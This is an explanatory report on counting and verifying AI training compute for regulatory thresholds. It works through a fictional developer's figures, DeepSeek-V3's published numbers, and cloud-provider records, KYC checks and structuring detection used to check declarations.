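| Pre-training | 8.4 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.4 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the practice problems | 0.8 | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Training the older model | 3.0 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
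| Failed runs | 1.5 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Total | | 10.6 | 9.8 | 15.1 |

Brenner could honestly report any of the three totals, and only the middle one keeps its model below the threshold.

Compute for reinforcement learning is easy to undercount. If Brenner applies the parameter formula only to the attempts it trained on, it misses the compute used to produce them. Erben and colleagues give an extreme example from outside language models. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to train on it. A total that left out the first number would be too low by a factor of more than 500. The share is much smaller for language models, but it is growing. The researchers cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model, after pre-training. If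 Brenner spent the same share, its total would be 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting any synthetic data.

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out of detailed tracking any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Brenner's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up 14% of the study's total, so Brenner could leave them out and report 8.4 × 10^24 operations. It would have to certify that the omitted operations are less than 20% of the total, so a reader could calculate that the true total might be as high as 8.4 × 10^24 / 0.8, or 10.5 × 10^24. That is above the threshold, so the certificate cannot show that Brenner's model is below it.

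Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data (training material written by a model) and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. On that wording, Brenner could publish its practice problems and reduce its total from 10.6 × 10^24 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, without changing the model.

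Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. Other models can learn from the same data, and an auditor can hardly tell from a dataset which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer discarded. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so a developer in the EU that excluded it would risk declaring too little compute.

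Brenner's older model raises the question of distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The Commission does not count the teacher's training or experiments that only taught the researchers something. Casper and colleagues count both, arguing that a narrow rule encourages developers to move as much compute as possible into the exempt activities. They make the same criticism of the guidance in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The brief leaves out discarded branches and calculations that developers repeat to save memory, and the Commission later adopted similar exclusions.

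Casper and colleagues' rule is harder to game but also harder to apply. A company may use what it learned from a failed experiment in its next five models, and it is not obvious which model's total should include the experiment's compute. The researchers concede that such grey areas will remain. They also make exceptions for open resources that a developer gets free from others and for work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues warn against the second exception because safety training can also make a model more capable. The Commission's rules seem more workable for a regulator that has to compare many developers, provided that developers also list what they left out.

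Combining finished models can change the total far more than any of this. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and starts one mixture-of-experts model from them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would count the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten figures, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They admit that developers could exploit their method to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence that this was becoming common.

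Number formats should not affect the total, since the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The study nevertheless suggests that the six in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for some models with one-bit parameters, a figure it derives from the energy the operations use, not their number. A developer that used 0.16 would cut its declared total by a factor of about 38, so a relying party should ask for the underlying operation count.

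The declared figure can also determine whether a company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 2.8 × 10^24 for Brenner's declared 8.4 × 10^24. If the company does not know Brenner's figure and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22, as long as Brenner's model does not count as posing systemic risk. Brenner's customers can therefore do about 84 times as much further training before they take on those duties if Brenner gives them a figure, so they have a reason to ask for one and little reason to question it.

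If Brenner itself modifies the model, everything it does after the start of the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, even after release. A model below the threshold at launch can cross it a year later through updates, so the Commission expects developers to keep monitoring the compute total.

### What a notification should contain

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that has to notify must give its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it reached the number, including any approximations. Brenner should estimate its cumulative compute before the large run begins, and if its plans already add up to 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP, it has to notify.

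The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but reporting two significant figures suggests more precision than the estimate has. If Brenner reports 8.4 × 10^24, the true total could be as high as 10.9 × 10^24, which is above the threshold but still within the margin. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold.

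A relying party needs more than the total to check it. The following list combines the evidence that Erben and colleagues recommend with the itemised accounts that Casper and colleagues propose:

- the total, marked as a forecast or a measurement, with the counting rules that the developer followed;
- active and total parameters, the number of tokens and the typical length of the texts, for each phase of training;
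- the number and type of chips in each phase, their number format and their peak speed in that format;
- utilisation, with an explanation of how the developer measured or predicted it;
- start and end dates, or the shortest and longest durations it plans for, with the hardware failures it expects;
- everything it left out of the total, with a rough size and a reason for each item;
- the arithmetic that leads from these inputs to the total.

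Erben and colleagues cite Meta's paper on Llama 3 as an example of such documentation, though it lacks full information on the training data and the exact dates. They advise against demanding logs for every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and the complete records would overwhelm a small regulator. Average utilisation, average number of working chips and total running time are enough for the calculation.

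A developer whose total stays below the threshold does not have to notify, so developers may never submit notifications for the models where these details matter most. A cloud provider or customer can still require the same list in its contract.

### Comparing the two formulas

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both calculations so that a regulator can compare them, which they call a check of concordance. An official can do this in a few minutes with a calculator, without access to the training run.

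The officer should first find out where the utilisation figure came from. Engineers often calculate it from the number of tokens the model processes per second, the number of operations each token requires and the chips' peak speed. If Brenner puts a percentage calculated this way into the chip formula, the result already depends on the model's parameter and token counts, so the two results will agree even if those counts are wrong. The comparison is an independent check only if utilisation was measured separately, for example with counters on the chips.

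Without such a measurement, the officer can turn the formulas round and calculate the utilisation that the other inputs imply:

utilisation = (6 × N × D) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × time)

For Brenner's pre-training this gives 40%, well within the usual range. If Brenner had declared the same chips and dates with 14 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be about 80%, which should prompt questions. But a developer that wants to stay below a threshold would understate its compute, which lowers the implied utilisation. Suppose Brenner really trained on 14 trillion tokens over 60 days, using 16.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it declares the chips and dates truthfully but only half the tokens, the implied utilisation is 20%, which is at the bottom of the usual range and which Brenner could blame on a slow network.

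The two methods can give different figures even when the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They consider a difference of more than a factor of ten implausible and treat it as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

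These tolerances are far too wide for Brenner. If its two calculations may differ by a factor of two, a declared 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true total of 16.8 × 10^24. If only a tenfold gap counts as evidence, the true total could be 84 × 10^24, more than eight times the threshold. The study defends loose accounting because thresholds are ten times apart, so even a large error matters little. That is reasonable for a model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 4 × 10^25, since both figures are above the EU's threshold. It doesn't help with models just below the threshold, whose developers have the most to gain from a small understatement.

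Agreement between the formulas is reassuring only if the declared figure, multiplied by the largest error the check would miss, is still below the threshold. That means a declared figure below 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the check could miss a twofold error, or below 10^24 FLOP if it could miss a tenfold one. Above the relevant limit, the relying party needs evidence from somebody other than the developer.

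Averaging the two results does not solve the problem either. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, though their annex recommends the harmonic mean. Suppose that Brenner's parameter calculation gives 8.4 × 10^24 and its chip calculation 11.7 × 10^24, an ordinary gap of 1.4 times. The geometric mean is 9.9 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, both below the threshold, while the arithmetic mean is just over it. It would make more sense to treat a model as above the threshold if either figure is, and let the developer explain why the higher one is wrong.

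A dishonest developer can avoid all these difficulties by changing every input at once. In the example above, Brenner trained for 60 days on 14 trillion tokens. If it declares 30 days and 7 trillion tokens, both formulas give 8.4 × 10^24 and the implied utilisation is an ordinary 40%. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the developer's own figures does not detect fraudulent reporting, just as comparing Hin Leong's papers did not help HSBC. Billing records from Brenner's cloud provider would expose the false dates, if the provider kept the records and someone could ask for them.

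### Electricity, test scores and outside estimates

A verifier can use electricity records to check the declared chip count and dates. Assuming each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, Brenner's 8,192 chips would use about 7.7 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. If the supplier's bill shows 15 million, the cluster probably ran about twice as long as Brenner declared.

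The figure has to come from a meter, however, because an estimate based on the declared compute would only repeat that declaration. Even a genuine bill may cover a whole building with several customers. It also shows how long the chips were working, but not what they were working on or how efficiently. Within the usual range of utilisation, Brenner's cluster could perform anywhere from 4.2 × 10^24 to 12.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so even a perfect record of chips and time could not show which side of the threshold the model is on.

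Test scores provide a check that does not depend on the developer's records. Since scores generally rise with training compute, Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training compute from its scores and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A regulator could make this estimate for any model it can use, including an undeclared one.

The relationship is loose, though. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one of them, and good training data can raise scores with little extra compute. In one experiment that the study cites, researchers raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Distillation has a similar effect. Progress in algorithms also makes old comparisons misleading. If it is worth a doubling of compute every nine months,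 as estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggest, a new model needs only a quarter of the compute of one that scored the same 18 months earlier, and an officer who ignored this would wrongly accuse an efficient developer of hiding three quarters of its training compute.

A high score is therefore a reason to ask questions, and an honest developer may have a good answer. A low score is even weaker evidence, because a developer can train or instruct a model to do badly on a test. Neither score is precise enough to distinguish Brenner's 8.4 × 10^24 from 10.6 × 10^24.

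Outside researchers combine several of these methods. Epoch AI estimates training compute for models whose developers publish nothing, using whatever is known about the models' chips, training time, size and performance. The quality of an estimate depends on which of these are missing. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and the Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for this chip in one of its examples. An outsider who knew only these two figures and assumed a run of two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation would estimate between 7.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold. A reliable report of the duration or the utilisation would narrow the range considerably.

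Outside estimates are still valuable because the developer does not control them. But an analyst who has only the developer's published figures will reproduce any mistakes in them. A relying party who finds that an outside estimate agrees with a declaration should therefore check whether the estimate relied on the same figures.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model for anyone to try the comparison. In a December 2024 technical report, it said the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It reported pre-training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

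The parameter formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chip-hours come to 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the implied utilisation is about 34%, which is ordinary for a run of this type. The dates are plausible too, since the cluster's 2,048 chips would take 54 days to use that many chip-hours.

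An outsider could easily get this estimate wrong. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's threshold. The number format also matters. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high, and training achieved only about 17% of that peak. An analyst who assumed 8-bit numbers and a typical 40% utilisation would get 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP from the same chip-hours, more than double the result of the parameter formula.

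None of this proves that DeepSeek told the truth. It released the model's parameters, so anyone can count them, but outsiders have to take its word for the number of tokens and chip-hours. Its declaration is still easier to rely on than Brenner's because the declared figure is so far below the threshold. DeepSeek would have had to leave out two thirds of the real total if the model had actually crossed 10^25.

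DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The chip-hours included the later stages of training, but DeepSeek stated that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it as the cost of developing the model from scratch, and some concluded that American companies were spending a hundred times too much.

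V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. Casper and colleagues argue that V3's true cost was much higher than $6 million because that figure leaves out the cost of this teacher model. The figure does exclude it, but adding the cost of R1 would count some spending twice, because DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 on V3's own base model. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute would exclude the teacher's training but include the compute used to generate private data with it. DeepSeek's breakdown lists 5,000 chip-hours for everything that followed pre-training and the extension to longer texts, with no separate entry for generating that data.

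The cost figure seems to have been correct for the work it covered, but people repeated it without the sentence that limited it to that work. A relying party that receives a compute figure through a press report or a customer's presentation should check the original declaration to see which stages of training the figure includes.

### Has any model passed 10^26?

In 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for Carnegie, reported estimates that a few models had reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while Brookings said that none had. The chip formula makes Brookings' statement hard to believe. Erben and colleagues note that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and passes 10^26 in 29 days. A run of two to four months, the usual length for leading models, would use between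 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used several times 10^26. A company could train a model on only part of its cluster, but it has little reason to build one this large and then use a quarter of it.

Brookings may have meant that no developer had confirmed a figure above the threshold. The public evidence still consists largely of outside estimates. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. By then there will be little doubt that California's law applies to at least one developer. Disputes will be about individual models close to the threshold, which outside estimates are least able to settle.

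## What a cloud provider can confirm from its own records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps a separate set of records that the developer cannot edit. If a declared figure is too close to a threshold to tell from the developer's own numbers whether the threshold was crossed, the provider's records are usually the first outside evidence a relying party can get.

A tax experiment provides evidence that such records change what people declare. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, which covered more than 40,000 people in Denmark who had filed tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported.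 The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

The researchers randomised the audits and the letters but not third-party reporting, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between wages and, say, self-employment income. The gap is still large. A developer who knows that the regulator will see the cloud bill is in much the same position as an employee whose wages have already been reported to the tax authority.

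### The records a provider already keeps

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of them to find out what data they collect. Providers already collect most of what a regulator would want, because they need it for billing and maintenance.

| Record | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
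|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers and to the internet | Whether the chips were busy and working together | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory (some providers only) | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
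| Code, training data, model settings | What the customer was computing | Providers do not normally collect this |

The last row contains much of what a compute declaration covers. The provider does not know how many parameters the model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so it cannot check a compute figure calculated from those numbers. It also cannot tell whether two jobs trained the same model, or whether the customer brought in a model partly trained elsewhere. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and install all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network but sees less of what happens inside each machine.

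A provider can use billing data to calculate the most computation a customer could have performed. Heim and colleagues multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time to get the customer's "compute budget", which no single job on those chips can exceed. If this ceiling is below the threshold, it may be enough to rule out a larger training run on those chips. For example, a customer that rented 1,000 H100 chips for 90 days could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, too few to train a model past 10^25 FLOP on that contract alone. The provider should state which number format it assumed, because the ceiling for 8-bit numbers is 1.5 × 10^25.

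Hardware measurements can lower the estimate. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and power draw gives a rougher indication of how heavily they were used. These measurements still give only a tighter upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because the provider cannot know that every operation contributed to that model.

### Seventy-five days on the bill

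Brenner AI, the fictional developer, declared 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for its model, equivalent to 30 days on 8,192 H100s at 40% utilisation. Suppose the regulator obtains the provider's bill and finds that Brenner rented all 8,192 chips for 75 days. Nvidia lists a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each chip, so the cluster could have performed at most about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in that time. At 40% utilisation it would have performed about 2.1 × 10^25, which is twice the EU's threshold and two and a half times what Brenner declared.

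The bill does not prove that Brenner lied, since it covers all the work done on the cluster. But Brenner still has to account for 45 days of cluster use. Each day of training at 40% utilisation adds 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so spending six of those days on this model would have taken it past 10^25 FLOP.

Some of them may have innocent explanations that the provider can check. If Brenner spent two weeks installing software and replacing faulty parts, the power log should be low for most of that time. If Brenner used the chips to serve an older model to paying customers, the provider should see steady internet traffic, which a large training run hardly needs. If Brenner sublet part of the cluster, it should be able to produce the contract and the tenant's name.

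The compute that Brenner used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and writing practice problems would account for about eight days at the same utilisation. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, all of this compute counts towards the total and raises it to 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so Brenner would be conceding that its model is above the threshold. Failed runs account for another five days and do not count towards the total.

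Brenner may say that it spent the remaining 32 days training a different model. This would be its most convenient answer, because 32 days at 40% utilisation come to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also just below the threshold. The officer then has to find out whether there were two models or whether the second run continued the first. The provider cannot tell, but Brenner can show which is true by producing the saved copies of each model from the start and end of each run.

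The officer should therefore ask Brenner for a calendar of all 75 days, listing the model, the purpose and the number of chips for each period. The officer should do this before showing Brenner the power and traffic logs, because a calendar written to fit the logs is much weaker evidence. The officer should also ask the provider whether Brenner, its parent or its subsidiaries rented anything else. The provider's certificate should report the purpose as the customer's statement, not as something the provider has verified.

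### Telling training from other work

A provider can also estimate what type of job was running. According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run in 2024 would have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant level, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little communication with outside networks. Serving a finished model to customers and forecasting the weather both look different from training.

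Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite work on data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt this would carry over to commercial clusters, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and a real customer's work would be messier.

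Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are frontier training runs. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 of the other jobs. If the provider reported every flagged job to the regulator, about five in six reports would be wrong. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what each large job is for, checking the declarations with the software, and having staff follow up the doubtful cases. That seems right, because a mismatch between the declaration and the job's pattern is more informative than the pattern alone.

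The patterns will also change as developers adopt new hardware and training methods, so a classifier that nobody updates will slowly stop working. A developer can make it fail sooner by disguising a training run, though this usually makes training slower and more expensive.

### Knowing the customer

The records are of little use if the provider doesn't know who its customer is. Banks have long had know-your-customer (KYC) duties, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted them to the cloud. Their scheme applies to customers whose purchases approach a set amount of compute, and it works roughly as follows:

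1. **Identity.** The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and checks them against government registers.
2. **Ownership.** It identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company. The US financial rule that Egan and Heim borrow covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.
3. **Purpose.** The customer explains in general terms what it needs the compute for and who else will use it.
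4. **Monitoring.** The provider watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern typical of training from a customer who said it would only run finished models, and for contracts that grow towards the threshold.
5. **Escalation.** If the source of a customer's money is unclear, or it asks for far more compute than today's leading models need, the provider investigates and, where the rules require it, reports the customer or cuts off access. It keeps a record of refusals as well as acceptances.

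The first two steps are mostly paperwork that companies have already done for their banks. The third is harder because a provider often cannot look inside an encrypted job. In that case, the customer's declared purpose is another unverified claim, though it is useful to have on file to compare with the bill.

Banking history suggests that such duties achieve little until somebody enforces them. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to be much less burdensome because it would affect only a handful of customers, but they wrote when few models had reached the scale of GPT-4. A threshold fixed at that level would cover many more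 today, which is one reason they wanted regular reviews.

The United States came close to imposing a scheme of this type. On 29 January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers and storage, verify the identity of every foreign customer. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), providers would have had to identify beneficial owners, and to report when they or their resellers learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model. The report would have included the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The government could have ordered a provider to close a malicious customer's account.

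Allison and Triolo point out that providers would have depended on customers for much of this information, because a provider has no record of how a customer tests its models or whether hackers have broken in. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, complained that the draft did not make clear what a "risk-based" identification programme would require. It also argued that the department had ignored which companies actually have access to customer information.

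The rule is still only a proposal. It originated in an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the draft incorporated comments from a first consultation that September, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024). The second consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected a final version by the end of that year. In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that called for reports on training runs. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gives the rule's status as "processing consultation", and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted. A relying party therefore can't assume that an American provider has carried out these checks, and should ask which ones it did.

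### End-use statements and the duty not to look away

Companies that export AI chips face a similar problem, because they have to know where a product will end up after they sell it. They commonly ask the buyer for an end-use statement, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a seller's liability can depend on what it knew, and the regulations define knowledge to include "reason to know". A seller that was aware of a high probability of diversion counts as knowing about it, and officials may infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

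The Commerce Department's guidance generally lets a seller rely on the buyer's statement unless the seller notices a red flag, such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product or a freight company named as the final destination. In May 2025 the department added red flags specific to AI chips, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run them. A seller that sees a red flag has to resolve it before going ahead.

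In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over end-use statements. According to the charges, two of them told a server supplier that the equipment would go only to the authorised end users, and the third falsely named his own company as the end user. Singapore's law minister said that the servers were worth about $390 million, came from Dell and Supermicro, might have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. These are allegations, but they show the weakness of an end-use statement. The buyer writes it, so a supplier with no other source of information cannot tell whether it is true.

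A cloud provider is better placed than an exporter because it keeps possession of the chips. It can see how much the customer uses them and, as Egan and Heim point out, can switch off access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip. If a "reason to know" standard applied to Brenner's provider, a 30-day training job on file and a bill for 75 days would be a red flag, and the provider could not defend itself by saying nobody had compared the two.

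The standard penalises a provider for ignoring evidence it already has, but does not generally require it to look for more. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in a Harvard law journal, the Commerce Department's draft rule took the same approach. It would have required providers to report large training runs they knew about, but not to search for them.

### Splitting a run between accounts

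A developer can keep the compute in each provider's records small by splitting a training run among several providers. Brenner could have rented the same number of chips from three providers in turn, for 25 days each, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. At 40% utilisation, each provider would have a record of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, while the model's true total was 2.1 × 10^25. Researchers call this "structuring", the term for splitting a large cash deposit so that the bank doesn't report it.

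Heim and colleagues think that a well-chosen threshold makes structuring impractical. If the threshold is slightly above what current models use and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to spread the run over more than ten providers, and few have enough chips. This argument was reasonable for the American threshold of 10^26 in early 2024. It does not work for the EU's threshold of 10^25, which leading models passed long ago and which Brenner can evade by using three providers.

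Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect compute structuring. Their method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training; that these providers record the metrics described above, know their customers, and share information on large jobs with each other or a central body; and that developers want to finish training within about 18 months. The assumption about sharing information is the hardest to satisfy. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other, and several governments would need to agree on a central body.

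The method first sorts individual jobs by three measures: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds the limits on all three, and as potential training if the job exceeds only one or two. The limit on total operations is low so that the pieces of a divided training run still exceed it. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

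A second procedure then adds up the computation used by a customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, as in Brenner's case, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data to have been training one model. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, the customer goes on a list for inspection. A developer could also disguise training as something else, but Seferis and Fist argue that it can only do this by adding fake activity, so the operations that training needs can still be counted.

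Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated jobs, so nobody knows how many honest customers it would flag, and the number could be large. They want the speed limit low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit would be the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s, and for the EU's threshold, about 110. Many ordinary AI companies rent that much. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss nothing, on the grounds that few companies can afford frontier training, but their limits would catch far more companies than that.

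The method also depends heavily on the identity checks, because the provider adds up jobs separately for each customer. If Brenner rented through three shell companies, it would appear as three unrelated customers, and the provider could not connect them unless it had traced each company's beneficial owners.

Seferis and Fist concede that no traffic would connect the jobs if the parts of a model could train separately with almost no communication. In the experiments they cite, researchers trained small models on four separate servers with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic when training frontier models, and that it was unclear whether such methods would work at that scale. But developers can also train the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model independently and combine them at the end. The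 Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all the combined parts, but no provider's records would show that anyone had combined them.

### Resellers, parent companies and investors

Many customers rent from a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and divides it among its own clients. The provider bills the reseller, so its records can be accurate about chips and hours without including the developer's name. One developer can also rent through several resellers. The proposed US rule would have extended the identity checks to foreign resellers for this reason. Without such a rule, the relying party has to ask both companies for records and check whether they match.

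If the developer owns its data centres, there may be no bill to check. The relying party then has the same problem as the Danish tax authority has with income that no third party reports. Heim and colleagues insist that a developer should not escape a provider's duties by calling its use internal, but they recognise that a company reporting on itself has a strong incentive to distort what it reports. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, more external scrutiny and, if necessary, direct inspections. Outsiders still hold some evidence, such as the chip manufacturer's sales records and the electricity company's meter readings, and a relying party should ask for those before accepting an internal log.

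A provider that invests in its customer has a less obvious conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon, and warn of unusually strong incentives to collude when both companies profit from rapid progress. An ordinary bill is trustworthy partly because the customer will dispute any hour it did not use and the provider will charge for every hour it did. Those opposing incentives weaken when the provider owns part of the customer or makes its investment in cloud credits. The record may well be accurate, but the relying party should treat it as coming from a related company and look for a meter reading or an auditor's check of the billing system.

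### Runs that nobody declared

The search for an undeclared run begins with the clusters large enough to have hosted it. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The chip formula gives only about 38,000 on the same assumptions, so a regulator that searched only for clusters of 60,000 or more would miss some that are large enough.

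Registers of clusters can have the same gap. President Biden's order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a third of that size could pass 10^26 operations in three months, and Brenner's 8,192 chips would have been far below the threshold.

Electricity use is harder to hide. Heim and colleagues note that EU rules already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. That is enough power for roughly 400 H100s. Brenner's cluster is more than 20 times that size, so the data centre housing it would be covered. They also support a register of chip sales, which would show where large numbers of chips had gone. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest data centres, which are difficult to conceal because they need their own power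 supply and cooling.

The regulator can then compare the clusters it has found with the runs that developers have declared. A large cluster with no declared run is a reason to ask questions, but not evidence of a violation, since its owner may use the chips to serve existing models or train several small ones. The traffic and power logs can help distinguish these uses from a large undeclared run, if the operator keeps the logs and has to hand them over. A company that trains an undeclared model on its own chips has little reason to keep or share them voluntarily. The first sign of such a run may be a model that performs better than any its developer has declared.

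### How far a provider may look

The US Constitution limits what the government can make providers do, and Lu argues that the limits depend on the type of data. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that people have no constitutional protection for the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business purposes. By the same reasoning, the government could probably obtain a customer's name, chip count and hours without a warrant. Lu thinks that encrypted code and training data are probably protected, but the courts have not settled the question, and some scholars disagree that encryption makes a difference.

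A provider's reasons for searching also matter. If a private company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent, bound by the constitutional limits on official searches. Courts have allowed Google and Facebook to scan for child abuse images because the companies had their own business reasons and no law required it. A provider that monitors power draw to keep its cluster running can make the same argument, but one that starts inspecting training data because a new law requires it probably can't.

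Lu also distinguishes facts from judgements. A law can probably require a provider to report that a customer used a certain number of chips on certain dates. A requirement to judge whether the model could assist in cyberattacks, which the draft US rule appeared to include, is harder to defend legally because it compels the provider to express an opinion that it may have no basis for. Forcing a provider to write decryption software would raise a similar objection. A reporting rule is therefore easier to defend if the regulator asks providers for measurements and draws its own conclusions.

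Heim and colleagues expect that American demands for information about European customers would conflict with EU privacy law, as earlier arrangements for sending personal data to the United States did. Allison and Triolo suggest that foreign developers instead report to their own governments, and that American providers confirm only that a notification took place.

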